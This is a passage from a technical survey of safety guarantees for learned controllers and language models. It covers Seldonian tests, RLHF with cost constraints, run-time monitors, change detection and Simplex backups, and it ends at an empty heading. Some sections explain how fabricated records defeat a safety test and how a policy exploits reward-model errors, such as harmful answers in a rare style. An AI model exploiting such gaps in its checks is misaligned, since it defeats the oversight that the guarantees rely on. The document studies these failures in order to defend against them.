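The figure of 49 follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The fabricated episodes raise the estimate in proportion to the largest weight, but the safety margin that the test subtracts is also proportional to that weight. When the weight is large, it cancels out, and k fabricated episodes among n genuine ones defeat the test roughly when

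k / (n + k) > √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) )

For n = 1,500 and δ = 5%, the smallest such k is 49. With 15,000 genuine episodes it is 151, or 1% of the data, so collecting more data makes the test more sensitive to a given share of false records. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of all the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of possible rewards, but a single record with an enormous weight almost entirely determines the estimate.

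Records can be wrong without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that 49 episodes could correspond to one morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump. However, their calculation is for the worst case, and accidental errors will seldom combine the largest weight with the highest reward.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights. The user must specify the maximum number of false records and how far they may raise the result. With a strict setting, weighted importance sampling in the diabetes task withstood up to 64 fabricated episodes. With a loose setting, it still failed at one. The limit on false records is a new assumption that engineers need to support with evidence, such as an audit of a random sample of records.

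An assessor can also ask for the records with the largest weights, trace each one to its source and repeat the test without them. If the policy then fails the test, the guarantee depends on those few records being correct.

### Language models and learned costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a Seldonian test to this process.

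The method trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It then searches for a language model with a high reward whose cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, stays below a set limit. Finally, it computes an upper bound on the candidate's average cost on held-out prompts, and returns no solution if that bound exceeds the limit. Under the theorem, the probability that the method returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

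This is a guarantee about the cost model's scores. It extends to harm as people would judge it only if the cost model is right about the answers that the new language model gives. The cost model learns only from comparisons. It predicts that people will judge answer 1 more harmful than answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(C₂ − C₁))

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs. If we add 5 to every cost, all these predictions stay the same, but a model that had passed the test may now fail. The comparisons alone therefore cannot establish that a cost of 0 separates harmless answers from harmful ones. Safe RLHF, the earlier method on which this one builds, has extra training terms that push harmful and harmless answers to opposite sides of zero, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. An assessor should ask for human judgements of answers with costs near the limit.

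The theorem also covers only prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose ordinary prompts have an average cost of −1 and one kind of manipulative prompt has an average cost of 10. If manipulative prompts make up 1% of the test, the overall average is −0.89 and the model passes. If their share in actual use rises above about 9%, the average becomes positive. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may cause this kind of shift by rephrasing their prompts to evade detection.

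The method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with a small language model, where the theorem allowed a failure rate of 10%. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The same cost model guided the training and judged the results. All 30 candidates passed the test, so the trials did not show that the test can reject an unsafe one. The trials also drew their training data by resampling, so they were not fully independent.

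A comparison by a separate judge is more informative about harm. GPT-4 compared answers from the new method and from Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts, and rated the new method's answers more harmless in 46% of cases, less harmless in 29%, and tied in 25%. This suggests a real improvement over Safe RLHF, but it does not estimate how often either model gives a harmful answer.

### Why a low error in the reward is not enough

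A reward or cost model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. In a 2025 ICML paper, which they summarize on LessWrong, Lukas, Leon Lang and four co-authors study this problem and call it error-regret mismatch. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

Suppose a chatbot receives a dangerous request and can respond in one of three ways. The learned reward is correct for the first two and wrong for the third:

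| Answer | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in ordinary words | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer in a rare style | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error on the training data is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. But reinforcement learning selects the policy with the highest learned reward, and that policy always gives the harmful answer in the rare style, even though this answer made up only a thousandth of the data. The policy's true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the worst possible.

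Lukas and colleagues call a data distribution safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen level L. They prove that any distribution that includes every possible answer is safe if ε is small enough. In their general setting, it is sufficient that

ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest probability in the data) · L

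where R is the true reward for one step and J is the expected discounted total reward of a policy. The factors before the smallest probability multiply to at most about 0.71. In the example, the rarest answer has probability 0.001, so to keep regret below 10% the error would have to be below about 0.00007, roughly a thirtieth of its actual value. If the rarest answer had a probability of one in a trillion, the error would have to be below about 7 in 100 trillion. Lukas and colleagues show that this condition is close to the best possible, since no bound can be looser by more than a factor of √2.

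For a fixed permitted error ε in the learned reward, there may be no safe data. Suppose ε is 1% and a chatbot can give harmful answers in 100 completely different styles. Whatever data the engineers collect, at least one style will make up no more than 1% of it, and the learned reward can be wrong about that style without exceeding ε. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but the problem can provably remain if the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

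Under these worst-case theorems, data counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model meets the error limit, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and they leave open how many real failures arise this way. They consider the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. An assessor can conclude that low training error does not establish safety, but cannot conclude that a model trained this way will fail.

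The mismatch also affects the test of Chittepu and colleagues. Training favours answers with a low learned cost, including harmful ones that the cost model scores too low, and the held-out test uses the same cost model. Engineers can find such errors by having people judge a random sample of the finished model's own answers. In the example, every one of those answers would be harmful, and the judges would notice at once. If 300 independent answers contain no harmful one, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 1%. This limit doesn't depend on the cost model, but it does depend on the judges recognizing harm and on the prompts resembling those in actual use.

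## Detecting a broken assumption while the system runs

Tests before release cover only the conditions that engineers thought to include. A run-time monitor checks whether observations agree with the assumptions behind the system's guarantee. If it raises an alarm early enough, a backup controller or a person can still prevent harm, even though the assumption remains false. A good monitor can therefore lower P(harm | not A), the probability of harm when an assumption has failed.

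### From a proof to a run-time test

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors from a safety proof. The proof is about a model that combines rules for the actions a controller may choose with equations for the physical motion that follows. ModelPlex turns this model into formulas that a computer can evaluate from sensor readings. A theorem prover verifies that whenever the formulas are true, the safety proof applies to what the real system has just done.

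The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller sets the inflow at least once every ε seconds, and the model allows an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, where x is the current amount of water and m is the maximum. With 0.1 litres of room left and ε = 0.2 seconds, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. The controller monitor compares each chosen inflow with this limit before the valve moves. If the inflow is too high, the system instead uses a default action that the proof covers.

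The model monitor checks whether the observed motion fits the equations. For a car that accelerates at a rate a for t seconds, the test of its speed is

v(new) = v(old) + a · t

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared should reach 20.2 metres per second after a tenth of a second. If the reading is 19.6, the tyres may be slipping, the road may be steeper than the model allows, or the sensor may be faulty, and comparing the two speeds is not enough to identify the cause.

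An alarm that only detects overflow would come too late, though it would be simpler. The model monitor can also be too late, because it compares past readings. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe. If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1 litres per second, this monitor lowers the limit in the example from 0.5 to 0.4. Without a correct bound on the deviation, the monitors can still detect a mismatch when the sensors take readings, but they cannot guarantee safety between readings.

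No real car would pass an exact test of its speed, so the monitor needs some tolerance. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second. The difference between two readings can then be wrong by up to 0.2, and a tolerance of 0.2 prevents false alarms from sensor noise. But the monitor is then guaranteed to detect an error in the acceleration only if the error changes the speed by more than 0.4 metres per second, the noise and tolerance combined. Over a tenth of a second, that requires an error of more than 4 metres per second squared. Comparing readings a full second apart reduces this threshold to 0.4 metres per second squared, but by then the car has travelled about 20 metres.

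### What the learner may do after an alarm

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines these monitors with a learning agent in a method called justified speculative control. After each step, the program checks whether the model explains the last transition. If it does, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. If it does not, the agent may choose any action, because the actions the monitor allows were proved safe only under that model. On ice, for example, braking that is safe in the model could make a car skid.

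The agent provably stays safe during learning if the model is accurate. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps in a world that matched the model, the learned policy did not crash from any of 12,848 starting states, while a policy from ordinary learning crashed from 10,492 of them. But the safe policy was not very useful, because the car fell too far behind from 96% of the starting states.

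In another test, the simulator broke the model's assumptions by moving the cars two units closer together on 5% of steps. The policy then crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. The theorem does not cover this test, so the result is evidence only about this kind of disturbance. When the disturbance occurred on half of the steps, rewarding the agent for returning to conditions the model describes reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

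Lifting every restriction after an alarm is hard to defend in general. A model that is slightly wrong about distance may still correctly predict that speeding up towards the next car is dangerous. Fulton and Platzer also note that some monitors give false alarms, because the theorem prover may replace the exact condition with a stricter one. In their method, a false alarm removes the protection while the model is still correct. Mitsch and Platzer's method instead switches to a fail-safe action, which is safe as long as the deviation from the model stays within its bound.

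### Acting safely for several models at once

In a later method, Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, the program does the following:

1. Discard each model that the last observation contradicts.
2. Allow only actions that are safe according to every remaining model.
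3. Let the learning algorithm choose among them.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and the candidate models give a braking rate of 8, 6 or 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 25, 33 or 50 metres, so at first the car must keep 50 metres clear. If it brakes once and slows at 6, the program discards the other two models, and 33 metres is enough.

The theorem guarantees safety if an accurate model is among the candidates and some action is always safe for all the models that remain. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop, which none of the three candidates allows for. Braking would contradict all three and leave no models. The published algorithm rules out no actions when no models remain, so the agent could then do anything. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case, but a real program needs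 a rule for it.

The algorithm also never restores a model it has discarded. If the car tests its brakes on a dry road and then enters a wet one, the algorithm may already have discarded the model that is now correct. In a task with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full list at the start of each stage. An operator could do the same whenever conditions may have changed.

In a cruise control simulation, an unknown factor, constant within each episode, multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204. The experiment supports the theorem when its assumptions hold, but does not show how often engineers will include the right model for a real car.

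A list of models cannot include every possible value of a continuous quantity. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety for a whole family of models and then uses noisy measurements to narrow the range of the unknown quantities. In one of its examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is B, the shield calculates the worst-case braking rate as θB − φ, using the lowest plausible θ and the highest plausible φ.

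With B = 1, θ at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1, a train at 20 metres per second may need up to 286 metres to stop. If measurements raise the lower limit on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper limit on φ to 0.02, that maximum falls to 215 metres. The guarantee still assumes a linear relationship, constant θ and φ, and Gaussian noise of known size. In another example, where the slope of the track is unknown, the guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant and overall limits on the slope's effect. The program replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so if leaves on the rails weaken the brakes after the measurements, the shield will keep using the shorter distance.

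### A quadrotor and a fan

An earlier experiment showed the value of a monitor on a real machine. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues let a small quadrotor learn to follow a vertical path indoors. A safety controller took over near the floor and the ceiling. Its calculations assumed that unmodelled forces changed the vertical acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared in either direction. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan near the floor.

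Without a run-time check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, even though the safety controller was still working. In a flight with the check, the safety controller took over as soon as measurements near the floor did not match the model, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected area.

The check uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that SafeOpt also uses. It uses recent measurements to compute the probability that the disturbance at the quadrotor's current state lies within the assumed range. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over until the probability recovers. A high threshold causes interruptions after minor deviations, but lowering it makes it more likely that the disturbance will leave its range before the controller acts.

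The check also caught an error in the system's own learning. In another flight, the system replaced a cautious disturbance range with one it had estimated from ten seconds of data. The new range was too narrow, but the check kept the quadrotor away from the ground until more data gave a better estimate.

The theoretical guarantee applies only to the current state, where the safety controller has at least the computed probability of keeping the calculated safety margin from shrinking. A guarantee for the whole flight would require checking the disturbance range over a region of states, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

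Fisac and colleagues also calculate how long a correct range stays correct. If the disturbance is now r inside its limit, and that gap can shrink at a rate of at most q, the range remains valid for at least r/q. With r = 0.5 metres per second squared and q = 5 metres per second squared per second, that is a tenth of a second. The rate q depends on Lipschitz constants, which are hard to know. The fan was a favourable case because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the measurements changed before the quadrotor reached the floor. A sudden downdraught just above the floor might leave too little time to react.

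After an alarm, the system needs a new set of safe states for the new conditions. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) sped up this calculation by starting from the previous solution and using a coarse grid first. For a simulated quadcopter with a two-variable model, the average time fell from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds when the disturbance had not changed. When wind appeared, it fell only from 2.43 to 0.71 seconds, and collecting data and training the disturbance model took most of the total time before the update. The calculation took 206.6 seconds for a ten-variable model. Until the new set is ready, the quadcopter has to stay in a smaller region where the old assumptions still hold.

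*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) warns that recomputing a shield from scratch during operation causes delays "that could be fatal". Its method instead prepares shields in advance for a family of safety requirements, such as avoiding the obstacles a robot may discover. Engineers still have to choose a family that includes the requirement the robot will face.

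### Estimating risk from incomplete observations

ModelPlex needs readings of every variable in its formulas, but the monitor often has less information. For example, a plane that is about to land may have only noisy camera images of the vehicles near the runway. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a hidden Markov model, which has states that the monitor cannot observe directly and probabilities for the observations each state produces.

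Their method learns an interval for each transition probability from simulated runs. During operation, the monitor uses the observations so far to compute the highest probability of a violation within a set number of steps under any model consistent with those intervals. If the true model lies within the intervals, this probability is never lower than the one computed from the same observations using the true model. Even a monitor that uses the true model can be wrong about a particular landing, because different vehicle positions can produce the same images.

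As with the robust shields, using intervals made the results more cautious. In a simulation where two robots had to avoid each other, monitors using single best estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval monitors almost always overestimated it. On another robot task, an interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for a monitor using single estimates. A drone that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds would have to keep flying while it waited for the result.

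Skurka and colleagues also withheld some state variables from the learner, which removes the guarantee that the estimates converge to the right values. In a simple board game, the interval monitor then underestimated some risks. On an airport model with 10,760 states, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one. The method estimates risk under the learned model without testing that model. If vehicles at the real airport move differently from those in the simulator, the monitor may report a low risk during a dangerous landing.

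### Detection delay and false alarms

Most statistical monitors need several observations before they can distinguish a real change from noise. The cumulative sum, a method from 1954, adds up how far the errors exceed their normal level. If e is the latest prediction error, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for noise, the running total g changes as follows:

g(new) = max(0, g(old) + e − ν − k)

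Suppose ν = 1, k = 0.2 and the alarm goes off at g = 5. If a change in the wind raises the average error to 1.5, the total grows by about 0.3 per step and reaches 5 after about 17 steps. A drone that checks 100 times a second and flies at 20 metres per second covers 3.4 metres in that time. If it needs 25 metres to brake, it must be at least 28.4 metres from the wall when the wind changes, even if the backup controller acts at once. Lowering the alarm level to 2 reduces the delay to about 7 steps but causes more false alarms. If the average error rises only to 1.15, the total tends to shrink, and the alarm may not go off for a very long time.

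False alarms accumulate because the monitor checks often. At 100 checks a second, a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each check produces one about every 17 minutes. Operators who face several false alarms per shift may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

An average delay can also hide bad cases. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the worst average delay. It is the largest expected delay over all possible times of the change, counting only runs without an earlier alarm. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves an upper limit on the delay of one detector, which is proportional to

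ℓ/Δ² + √(νℓ)/|Δ|, where ℓ = log( e(ν + 1) / (αβ|Δ|) )

In this formula, Δ measures the size of the change, ν is the number of observations before it, α is the permitted probability of a false alarm, and β is the permitted probability of exceeding the limit. Halving Δ at least quadruples the first term and at least doubles the second. The limit also grows with ν, so the detector may react more slowly after a long period without a change.

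The theorem assumes that observations are independent and that their distribution changes only once. A drone's successive positions are not independent, because each depends on the one before. Prediction errors may be closer to independent, but engineers need to test this before relying on the limit.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in experiments that more sensitive settings detected a change earlier but raised many more false alarms before it. A detector that used the raw reward of each episode raised almost no alarms, but it did not detect the change reliably. The delays were measured in episodes. If an episode is a whole flight, even a one-episode delay is too long to prevent a crash on the first flight in the new conditions.

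Reported delays can be misleading when a detector misses some changes. That study averages only over runs in which the detector noticed the change, whereas *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) counts a miss as an infinite delay. If a detector catches one change in ten, always after five steps, the first approach gives an average delay of five and the second gives an infinite median delay. In the latter paper's tests on images and artificial data, almost all methods kept false alarms below the intended 5%, but a standard method reached 10% in one setting when the change came after 500 or more observations. An assessor should therefore ask for the share of missed changes and for results from long runs.

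How well a detector works also depends on the kind of change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors identified corrupted observations and sudden switches in conditions with high accuracy, but delayed observations and changes in how actions affect motion remained difficult to detect. Changes in how actions affect motion are especially important for a shield, because its guarantee depends on what each action can lead to.

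As an agent learns, its policy changes and takes it to new states. A detector that flags unusual states may then raise an alarm even though the environment has not changed. A detector can avoid this problem by comparing each observed next state with the one a model predicted, if the model is accurate in the new states.

The earlier bound on harm can include the probability that an alarm comes in time. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of broken assumptions early enough, and the backup controller then prevents harm in 95% of those cases. If harm is certain when the alarm is late or missing, P(harm | not A) is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. With 10% doubt about the assumptions and a δ of 0.01, the total bound falls from 10.9% to 3.3%. This calculation leaves out any harm that false alarms cause. The 80% must come from tests with the kinds of failure likely to occur in use, because a monitor that detects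 every corrupted reading may still miss a weak brake.

### Failures without an early sign

A monitor can detect that an assumption has failed only if the failure changes something a sensor measures. A hairline crack in a drone's rotor arm may not affect the drone's speed or position until the arm breaks. A vibration sensor might detect the crack earlier, but someone has to think of the hazard and install the sensor.

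Some assumptions stay untested because the system never does anything that would reveal a failure. A drone that cruises at a steady speed gets no information about its maximum braking. If ice has weakened its motors, the first sign may come during an emergency stop. One version of Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method deliberately chooses actions that distinguish between models, provided those actions are safe under every model not yet ruled out. An operator can apply the same idea by having the drone brake hard in open air before it flies between buildings.

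The table gives the first sign of four failures and a way to get an earlier one.

| Broken assumption | First sign without extra checks | Possible earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wind stays within its limit | The drone moves differently from the prediction | A wind sensor on a nearby roof |
| The drone can brake at the stated rate | It stops too slowly in an emergency | A braking test in open air |
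| The rotor arms are sound | An arm breaks | A vibration sensor or an inspection |
| The map shows every cable | The drone hits a cable | A camera trained to detect cables |

For each assumption, an assessor can compare the time from the first measurable sign of failure to the resulting harm with the time needed for detection, switching and braking. If the first sign is the harm itself, the monitor does not reduce the risk from that assumption. The engineers then have to add another source of warning, leave a larger safety margin or accept a bound that includes the full uncertainty about that assumption.

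## Handing control to a trusted backup controller

An alarm prevents harm only if a safer controller can take over in time. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine. Nobody has to trust it.
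- A backup controller is simple enough to analyse. It typically stops the machine or holds it steady.
- A switch, driven by a run-time monitor, decides which of the two is in control.

With this design, engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network, but they have to justify their trust in the backup and the switch. Nesti and colleagues run the network under Linux on one isolated part of a chip, and the backup and the monitor on another part with more predictable timing. If the network's output is late, the system can switch to the backup.

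### Switching while recovery is still possible

A backup can keep a machine safe only if it takes over while the machine is in one of certain states, which form the backup's recoverable region. The backup takes effect some time after the monitor detects a problem, and the machine must still be in this region then. Nesti and colleagues warn that the backup will probably be unable to recover the machine once the learned controller has taken it out of the region.

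For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the distance it needs is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking. It needs 50 metres, so the switch must act while the obstacle is at least that far away. On a wet road with braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres.

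If the engineers set the switch to 50 metres and the road is wet, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. On a dry road, it hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second if the delay is one second instead of half a second. The formula also assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the learned controller is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared when the monitor detects the problem, the vehicle needs almost 57 metres to stop on the dry road.

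One false assumption about tire grip can make the learned controller, the switch and the backup fail together. A learned controller trained only on dry roads may drive too fast in the rain. The switch then acts too late because its formula uses the braking rate for dry roads, and the backup brakes only half as hard as its designers expected. An assessor therefore can't count the three parts as independent protections.

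The engineers could use the wet-road distance everywhere, but the backup would often interrupt safe driving on dry roads. They could also measure the grip with a braking test, as in the earlier drone example.

### What a safety proof assumes about the backup

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove that a driverless car with a backup layer always takes an action that satisfies its safety constraints. They make three assumptions:

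1. Every action that passes the safety check really satisfies the constraints.
2. The car starts in a set of states where the backup always has a safe action that keeps the car in that set.
3. The safety software operates only in conditions for which its designers have shown it to be valid.

The proof covers both possible sources of the chosen action. An action from the learned controller has passed the check, so it is safe by the first assumption, and an action from the backup is safe by the second assumption.

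This argument covers one step. For the car to stay safe over a whole journey, the constraints must also keep the learned controller inside the recoverable set, just as a shield blocks actions that could lead to a state with no safe way out.

The third assumption limits the car's speed. Bansal and colleagues build on a lidar method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, the method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.6 metres high only within 50 metres. The car can then travel at up to 20 metres per second on the dry road in the earlier example, but only 14.6 on the wet road. A lower obstacle would reduce both speeds.

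In the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, the backup can only bring the car to a full stop. Stopping can reduce performance a lot, even when the learned controller has made no mistake. Their version first sends the violated constraints to the learned controller, which calculates another action, and the backup takes over only if that action also fails the check. The switching distance has to include how far the car travels during this second calculation. If the calculation takes 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 4 metres.

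### Finding the recoverable region and using several backups

A common way to find a recoverable region is to use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its desired state and keeps decreasing while the backup is in control. The region this gives is safe but often much smaller than the full recoverable region. Reachability analysis calculates where the system could go and can find a larger region, but it is often too slow for an on-board computer.

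In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the slow calculations before deployment. They first prove that the backup stabilizes the system from a small core region. Then they add states from which the backup provably brings the system safely into the core. They repeat this for different operating conditions, and during operation a program assembles the region for the current conditions. The vehicle would then use 50 metres on dry roads and 90 on wet ones, provided it can detect which kind it is on. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control decisions.

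Their switch can also choose among several backups. A vehicle 40 metres from an obstacle on the dry road can no longer stop in time, but may be able to steer into an empty lane. A steering backup therefore enlarges the recoverable region, although steering also needs grip and someone has to establish that the lane is empty.

Switching repeatedly between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. One remedy is to require each backup to stay in control for a minimum time. Suppose switching backups can double the distance from the desired state, measured by the Lyapunov functions, and each backup halves that distance every second. Each backup must then stay in control for more than a second, or the distance may never shrink. Jäger and colleagues tested their design in simulation and on a real wheeled robot following a path. The design kept the robot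 safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving.

### Keeping a backup's ability to reach a goal

Some backups have to bring a system to a goal and keep it there, for example by swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combine such a backup with a learned policy in a way that preserves this property. Their program, CALF-Wrapper, uses the learned policy's critic, a network that estimates the future reward from each state. The program stores the critic's value for the starting state and then chooses a controller at every step:

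1. At the goal, it uses the backup.
2. Elsewhere, if the critic's current value exceeds the stored value by at least ν, it stores the new value and uses the learned policy.
3. In all other cases it uses the learned policy with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise the backup.

The critic's values have an upper limit, so the stored value can rise by ν only a limited number of times. If it starts at −100, cannot exceed 0 and ν is 5, it can rise at most 20 times. The probabilities in the last rule have a finite sum, so the random uses of the learned policy also stop eventually, with probability one. If the probability at step t is 0.99^t, the expected number of random uses is at most 100. Once the rises and random uses have stopped, the backup is always in control. If the backup reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, so does the combination. The proof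 requires the critic's values to have an upper limit but doesn't require them to be accurate.

The backup must succeed from every state, including any state the learned policy may leave the system in. This is a strong assumption for a real machine. A drone's backup, for example, may work from any normal flying position but fail when the drone is upside down.

Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not prevent constraint violations on the way to the goal, so a drone could hit a wall and still satisfy the theorem if it later reached its landing pad. The theorem also sets no deadline for reaching the goal. If the probability at step t is 0.999^t, the learned policy may control, on average, more than 90% of the steps in a 200-step flight.

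A further theorem does limit times and distances if the backup approaches the goal at a known rate. The chance of being more than R from the goal at any point within T steps is at most (T + 1)Δ/R, where Δ is a limit on the expected distance. With Δ = 1 metre, T = 1,000 steps and R = 100 metres, this bound is about 10. Probabilities are never above 1, so the bound gives no information about whether the drone stays within 100 metres.

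In four simulated tasks, CALF-Wrapper could perform well while always reaching the goal. The method is useful when the main danger is failing to reach the goal. If the danger is collisions, the system also needs a shield or a Simplex switch.

### Recovery policies during training

A backup can also protect a robot while it learns. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery policy takes over whenever a simulated robot leaves a region around its upright position. The recovery policy is itself a neural network, trained beforehand to keep the robot standing. The region grows as the main policy learns, so the recovery policy intervenes less often.

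The table compares this method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, used without a recovery policy. The fall counts are averages over ten training runs. The last column also includes falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21.3 times |
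| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

Excluding falls during the recovery policy's own training, the reductions are 255-fold, 43-fold and 21-fold. These larger figures apply if the recovery policy learns in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but it must then also work on the real robot. Several training runs can share one recovery policy, so it needs to be trained only once.

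Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery policy as permanent. At the end of training, the policy still controlled the Go1, a four-legged robot, on about 5% of steps. When they switched it off, the robot fell in 39% of episodes. Removing such a policy after training would therefore take away protection the robot still needs.

How the main policy learns from interventions also matters. On Ant, where the recovery policy was unreliable, adaptations of two older methods that used the same recovery policy had more than 50,000 falls each, compared with 37,600 for PPO. Both adaptations record the main policy's proposed action at steps where the recovery policy was in control. SafeExplorer leaves these steps out of the ordinary policy update and separately trains the main policy to imitate successful recoveries.

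### When a backup makes things worse

On another simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the switching rule and changed only the recovery policy. They first tested each policy from 200 states in which the robot was about to fall and measured its catch rate, the share of these states from which it returned the robot to the safe region. Each training run then lasted eight million steps.

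| Recovery policy | Average falls in training | Steps per fall |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 97% | 9,634 | 830 |
| None | 37,954 | 211 |
| Catches 72% | 120,080 | 67 |
| Catches 58% | 115,608 | 69 |

The two weaker policies led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy, and the robots learned almost nothing about walking. A likely reason is that an unreliable recovery policy keeps taking over and failing, so the main policy gets little useful practice and keeps leading the robot into unsafe states. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a similar cycle on Ant.

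A catch rate of 72% means the backup succeeds in 72% of emergencies, but adding the backup to the system can change how many emergencies occur. An assessor who uses the catch rate to estimate P(harm | not A), the probability of harm when the assumptions have failed, also needs to know how often the complete system will rely on the backup.

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate before training the main policy. In the Walker2D study, the catch rate predicted the result, but the reward the recovery policy earned in its own training did not. The test states should be those in which the switch will actually hand over control, because a backup that works from gentle starting positions may fail when it takes over a robot that is already falling.

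Even the policy with the 97% catch rate helped little when the switch was badly designed. An earlier switching rule measured the robot's distance from its upright position in a way that could miss a vertical collapse. With this rule, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over, and the tests still averaged between 33,000 and 35,500 falls with the better recovery policy. A new rule measured height and tilt relative to the values at which the robot counts as fallen, and reduced falls to 9,634. The robot earned about 25% less reward than with PPO alone.

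### Systems with no obvious safe stop

Stopping is a good backup for a slow robot in an empty warehouse, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. For such systems, the backup has to perform an essential task for as long as necessary or until another controller can take over.

The recoverable region can depend on the time available. Suppose a drone has enough battery for four minutes of flight and the nearest landing place is three minutes away. It can hover for at most one minute before it has to leave. A backup that only hovers is therefore safe for one minute, and the engineers need another that can fly to the landing place and land. If wind makes the flight take four minutes, the drone has to leave at once.

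Software agents also need a suitable backup. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave the records inconsistent. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, suggest options such as restoring the database to an earlier state, telling the user that the agent is stuck, or giving the task to another model. Restoring a database works only if someone saved a copy beforehand, and it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. Engineers can test a backup by interrupting the agent at many points and checking the result each time.

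### Learning when to take the safe option

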